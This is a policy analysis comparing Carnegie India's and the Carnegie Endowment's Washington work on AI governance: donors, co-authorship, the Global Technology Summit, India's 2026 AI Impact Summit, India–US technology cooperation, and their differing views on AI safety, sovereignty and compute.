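The Washington technology programme also takes money from AI companies, in larger sums than Carnegie India does. In the year to June 2024, Google gave between $550,000 and $999,999 to that programme and to the Endowment's scheme for corporate donors. Google India gave Carnegie India less than $100,000. OpenAI gave the Washington programme between $100,000 and $249,999 and does not appear among Carnegie India's donors.

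Large foundations balance this money in Washington. The Ford, Hewlett, Packard, Tides and Patrick J. McGovern foundations each gave the Endowment at least $1 million that year and supported its technology programme, although Ford, Hewlett and Packard also paid for other work. McGovern's $1 million went towards AI policy work. Carnegie India has no foundation donor that large, and its biggest, the Tata trust, has ties to a group that includes a major software company. Google is the only corporate group among the 2024 donors to both Carnegie India and the Washington technology programme.

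## AI governance work in New Delhi and Washington

Carnegie India and the Endowment's Washington programmes share few donors and do most of their AI work separately. Their staff speak at the same conference, and at least one scholar in New Delhi has built on an argument from Washington. But Carnegie India prepared for India's February 2026 AI Impact Summit mostly with Indian partners, and its scholars wrote about the summit without co-authors from Washington.

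### Who writes the papers

Eight AI publications from 2024 to 2026 roughly show who works with whom. Six are essays from a collection on the AI Impact Summit, *For People, Planet, and Progress* by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026). The other two are Mohanty and Singh's *Advancing the India-U.S. Partnership on AI* (2024) and Joshi's essay on sovereign AI.

| Subject | Authors | Centre and programme |
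| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI summits so far | Nidhi Singh | Carnegie India, Technology and Society |
| AI safety at the summits | Tejas Bharadwaj | Carnegie India, Technology and Society |
| A shared library of AI uses | Shruti Mittal, Nidhi Singh | Carnegie India, Technology and Society |
| Water and power for data centres | Adarsh Ranjan | Carnegie India, Technology and Society |
| AI hardware | Konark Bhandari | Carnegie India, Technology and Society |
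| Languages in AI | Charukeshi Bhatt | Carnegie India, Technology and Society |
| India–US partnership on AI | Amlan Mohanty, Ashima Singh | Carnegie India, Technology and Society |
| Sovereign AI in India and the UAE | Shreya Joshi | Washington, Democracy, Conflict, and Governance |

Seven of the eight pieces come from Carnegie India and one from Washington. None has authors from both cities. The sample is small, with six pieces from a single collection and none from Washington's Technology and International Affairs Program, so it cannot rule out joint papers elsewhere.

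Authors' job titles are better evidence of collaboration than the labels on the Endowment's website, which can make this work look more joint than it was. The website lists Mohanty and Singh's essay under both the Endowment and Carnegie India, although both authors worked in New Delhi. The 2026 collection has the Endowment's Washington address at the foot of the page, but all six of its authors belong to Carnegie India.

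### The Global Technology Summit

Carnegie India holds the Global Technology Summit with India's foreign ministry. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit* describes the event as annual, although the ninth edition took place in April 2025 and the tenth in December 2026.

Katherine Charlet, then director of the Washington technology programme, spoke at an early edition in December 2017. She was on a panel about new technologies in business and security with a former Indian deputy national security adviser, according to the agenda from Carnegie India (2017). No session that year had AI in its title. The speakers discussed topics including cooperation with Japan, digital payments, electric vehicles and biotechnology. Charlet's visit is therefore evidence of contact between the two programmes but not of joint work on AI.

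By 2025 much of the agenda concerned AI. Carnegie India's *Report 2025* (2025) counts 98 speakers and 2,002 people attending in person, more than at any earlier edition. Subrahmanyam Jaishankar opened the event as foreign minister, having spoken in 2017 as the ministry's top civil servant. The public sessions covered AI and cybersecurity, AI's use of energy, India's upcoming AI summit, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model had performed well with modest resources. Four of the seven speakers on a panel about the promise of AI came from companies that sponsored the event.

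Two people from the Endowment in Washington spoke in public in 2025. Ashley Tellis joined three panels, on technology partnerships, the India–US TRUST initiative and American tariffs. Evan Feigenbaum joined two, on tariffs and the direction of world politics. Neither spoke on the panels devoted to AI, though AI is one of TRUST's subjects. Carnegie India listed nobody from the Technology and International Affairs Program among the public speakers. Staff from that programme may have been among the more than 180 people who took part in closed-door sessions, whose names Carnegie India did not publish.

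The tenth summit ran from 2 to 4 December 2026. Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026) announced its theme as how countries could strengthen partnerships while moving their supply chains away from risky suppliers. Rodríguez Delis's *Expertos internacionales debaten sobre geotecnología en India* (2026) reported that the ministry expected more than 350 speakers, ten closed-door sessions and more than 25 public ones. The speaker figure probably includes people in the closed sessions, whom Carnegie India counted separately in 2025, so the increase from 98 speakers may be smaller than it looks. One of the four tracks was about using AI on a large scale.

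Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had left the Endowment's presidency in July, spoke there as chief global affairs officer of the AI company Anthropic. According to Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate* (2026), he argued that India must be part of the global debate on AI, which should not be only about the United States and China. He also said that democracies should stay at the frontier of AI, even if that sometimes requires export controls. His appearance reflects Carnegie's personal networks but was not participation by the Endowment.

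### Carnegie India and the AI Impact Summit

The Indian government's AI Impact Summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. It was the first in the developing world. About 600,000 people attended, including 22 heads of state or government, according to Singh and colleagues.

Carnegie India began discussing the event ten months ahead, at the Global Technology Summit in April 2025. It held a closed-door session there on what India's summit should achieve, and S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the electronics and IT ministry, gave a speech on the plans. Participants in the session wanted the event to focus on practical benefits in farming, health and education, and to give smaller businesses and developing countries a voice. They also wanted continuity with the commitments governments and companies had made at earlier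 summits.

On 11 December 2025, Carnegie India and the foreign ministry held an official pre-summit event in New Delhi, described in Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* (2025). The event covered how AI could measurably improve people's lives, for example through medical diagnosis and crop forecasts.

Five days later, Carnegie India held a closed-door roundtable with policymakers and technology leaders in Menlo Park, California. It partnered with the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), another Indian think tank, and ORF America, its American affiliate. ORF America's *The Need for New Deals* lists four speakers: Rudra Chaudhuri and Amlan Mohanty of Carnegie India, Samir Saran of ORF, and Rahul Matthan of the law firm Trilegal. Carnegie India held this American event with a different think tank, although the Endowment has its headquarters in the United States.

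Participants at the roundtable said India should choose a few priorities instead of trying to cover all of AI. They wanted it to build on its digital public infrastructure and to put data centres ahead of chip manufacturing in the near term. They also worried about "model assurance", a guarantee that a country could keep using foreign AI models if political relations changed. Open models, which users can run themselves, offer some protection against being cut off, but participants feared that these models were falling further behind the best closed ones, which would leave developing countries with weaker technology.

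India took only part of this advice. The government organised the summit around seven working groups, on subjects ranging from skills to science, so it did not narrow the agenda much. It did give practical uses of AI a central place, but Carnegie India's partners in the government already favoured that approach in April. The roundtable took place only two months before the summit and probably changed little.

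In January 2026, Carnegie India and ORF also worked with India's mission to the United Nations on an event in Geneva about resilience to cyberattacks. ORF's *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* includes the event.

Carnegie India was also a "knowledge partner" to the summit's working group on AI for economic growth and social good, and it contributed to the Global AI Impact Commons, one of the group's main results. The Commons is an online library of AI projects that have already helped people such as farmers, students or patients. Each entry records what the project achieved and what money, staff and technology another country would need to copy it. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that is now being tested in African countries with similar legal systems.

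In the April 2026 collection, Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh assessed the Commons and disclosed Carnegie India's part in it in a footnote. Their assessment is favourable, but they warned that the library would become unreliable without permanent funding and regular checks, and they suggested adding projects that had failed. Because they were in effect reviewing their own centre's work, an outside evaluation is still needed to establish whether the Commons works.

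The collection is also positive about the summit's diplomacy. Bharadwaj noted that 92 countries had endorsed the summit's declaration, including the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused to sign the Paris text a year earlier, and took this as a sign that India had balanced competing approaches to AI. Countries may instead have signed because the declaration required little of them. It was voluntary, and the United States used the same summit to object to any global governance of AI. Both explanations could be partly right, but the number of signatures is weak evidence that governments agreed on much.

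Washington's work on the summit included Joshi's essay on sovereign AI, which appeared in June, seven weeks after Carnegie India's collection. The essay centres on a supercomputer deal that G42, an Emirati technology group, made on the sidelines of the summit, with an Emirati university and the American chip company Cerebras as partners. The Indian and Emirati governments formalised the deal in May. The essay and the collection covered the same week in New Delhi, but they appeared in different series and were written for different programmes.

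### The India–US working group

The India-U.S. Emerging Technologies Working Group, whose members all come from Carnegie India, has followed the two governments' work first under the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) and then under TRUST.

Mohanty and Singh wrote their 2024 essay for the group's series. They drew on closed-door discussions at the Global Technology Summit in December 2023, which coincided with a review of iCET by senior officials from both countries. They proposed that India and the United States should:

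- agree on standards for AI, including tests of the safety and performance of large language models before consumers can use them;
- help poorer countries get access to computing power;
- share data so that models work better in Indian languages;
- use AI together in cyber defence, intelligence and military training;
- cooperate on research and skills, with easier American visas for Indian workers and fewer export barriers for high-performance computers.

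The discussions continued at the April 2025 summit, where officials from both countries met company representatives, lawyers and researchers to discuss how to build more AI infrastructure in India with American technology. Diplomats call this kind of meeting "Track 1.5" because it mixes official talks (Track 1) with unofficial ones (Track 2). Participants complained mainly about the AI Diffusion Rules, American export controls that capped the number of advanced chips India could buy. They asked the United States to simplify the rules and rationalise the caps while keeping the main security aims.

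Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology and national security in the Biden White House, defended the purpose of those rules in a public session. He said they were mainly meant to stop China from getting advanced computing through other countries and to deal with subsidised AI infrastructure in the Gulf, not to hold back Indian AI. That may be true, but a cap on chips still limits Indian buyers.

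American officials and companies took part in the discussions behind this work, and Tellis joined the public panel on TRUST. But Carnegie India ran the events, and its staff wrote the 2024 essay. The work is more a collaboration between Carnegie India and the American government and industry than between two Carnegie offices.

### Where their arguments meet

The two offices' views are closest on sovereign AI. Joshi described sovereignty as a matter of degree, because a country can control some parts of an AI system, such as its data, while importing others, such as chips. American and Chinese companies supply most of those parts. Nvidia alone supplied the processors for 52% of the AI infrastructure projects in an international survey that Joshi cited. In the Carnegie India collection, Bhandari also advised against trying to build everything at home.

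Bhandari's essay is the best evidence that ideas travel between the offices. It took up an argument by scholars at the Endowment that some countries, including India, could suffer AI's harms while gaining little from it. They suggested that such a country should find a bottleneck between AI progress and its real-world effects, then build its economic and foreign policy around that bottleneck, giving it leverage with the powers that control AI. Bhandari credited the idea to "certain scholars from Carnegie", much as one would cite people at another institution.

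For India, Bhandari proposed packaging and testing central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that data centres use alongside specialised AI chips. Demand for CPUs rose in late 2025 as companies ran more AI models. Packaging them is much easier than making the most advanced AI chips, and India is already building factories to do it. Bhandari also noted that India helps make Apple's devices, which could bring the country closer to the Taiwanese company that makes Apple's chips.

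The plan's weakness is that a bottleneck gives a country leverage only if its customers cannot easily go elsewhere. If India could take up CPU packaging because it is relatively easy, so could other countries. India could still earn money and gain experience from the work, but it would need a larger share of the market, or a skill that others lack, before it could use packaging as a bargaining tool.

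The New Delhi and Washington work on computing power differs partly because the two countries are in different positions. Mohanty and Singh started from India's need for access to a scarce resource that a few Western countries hold. In *The Compute Coalition*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Washington technology programme, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil started from the balance of power and argued that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. These aims are compatible if the United States treats India as a full member of the democratic side and sells it the chips it wants, but they conflict when export controls meant for China also limit India, which was the complaint in New Delhi in 2025.

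The New Delhi and Washington programmes differ most in how much they emphasise AI safety. The Washington programme gives prominence to the race towards advanced AI and its large-scale risks, but Nidhi Singh welcomed the New Delhi summit's shift from the dangers of the most advanced models to the use of AI in poorer countries. Singh thinks development is a legitimate main purpose for international cooperation on AI and does not have to wait until governments have dealt with safety.

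Bharadwaj was more concerned that the summits had dropped their focus on AI safety. By Bharadwaj's count, the Bletchley declaration referred to AI safety 15 times, the Seoul declaration 14 times and the Paris statement 6 times. The New Delhi declaration did not mention safety and used the phrase "secure and trusted AI" instead. One working group did propose a shared collection of safety tests for developing countries.

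Participants at the April 2025 Global Technology Summit recommended that India set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Testing is expensive, so large companies and a few governments' institutes do most of it. Bharadwaj later suggested that Switzerland, the next host, start talks on an independent body that would audit models for the whole world, patterned on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Bharadwaj saw little political support for a watchdog with powers like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The CERN model would require less of governments because it would pool money and expertise without giving inspectors authority over a country's companies.

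This proposal would suit many people who work on frontier risk in Washington, since it would give poorer countries access to tests for dangerous models as well as for everyday errors. Singh's argument is harder to reconcile with their priorities. If advanced AI could cause a global disaster, even countries that use little of it would suffer, so they could not put safety second. Singh has the stronger case if such a disaster is unlikely, because better diagnosis or schooling would matter more to most Indians. The disagreement is largely about how likely and how close the worst risks are, which the collection leaves open.

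Carnegie India's support for light regulation is less clear than its events suggest. Speakers at the 2025 summit wanted India to put innovation ahead of excessive regulation, and participants in the California roundtable warned against regulating too early. Those were the views of participants, many of them from industry. Mohanty and Singh described India's approach as "light-touch" and contrasted it with the mix of voluntary promises and reporting requirements then in place in the United States, but they did not argue at length for either.

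Adarsh Ranjan argued for tougher rules on the data centres that run AI. India had about 1.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and may have 9 gigawatts by 2030, much of it in cities that are short of water. Developers do not need a full environmental assessment to build a data centre, and the government's efficiency guidelines are only advisory. Ranjan's estimates of water use are hard to reconcile. At 25.5 million litres a year per megawatt, India's data centres would have used about 38 billion litres in 2025, but the same essay gives a national estimate of 150 billion. Even the lower figure supports the case for binding rules, because it would add to demand in cities where farms and households already compete for water.
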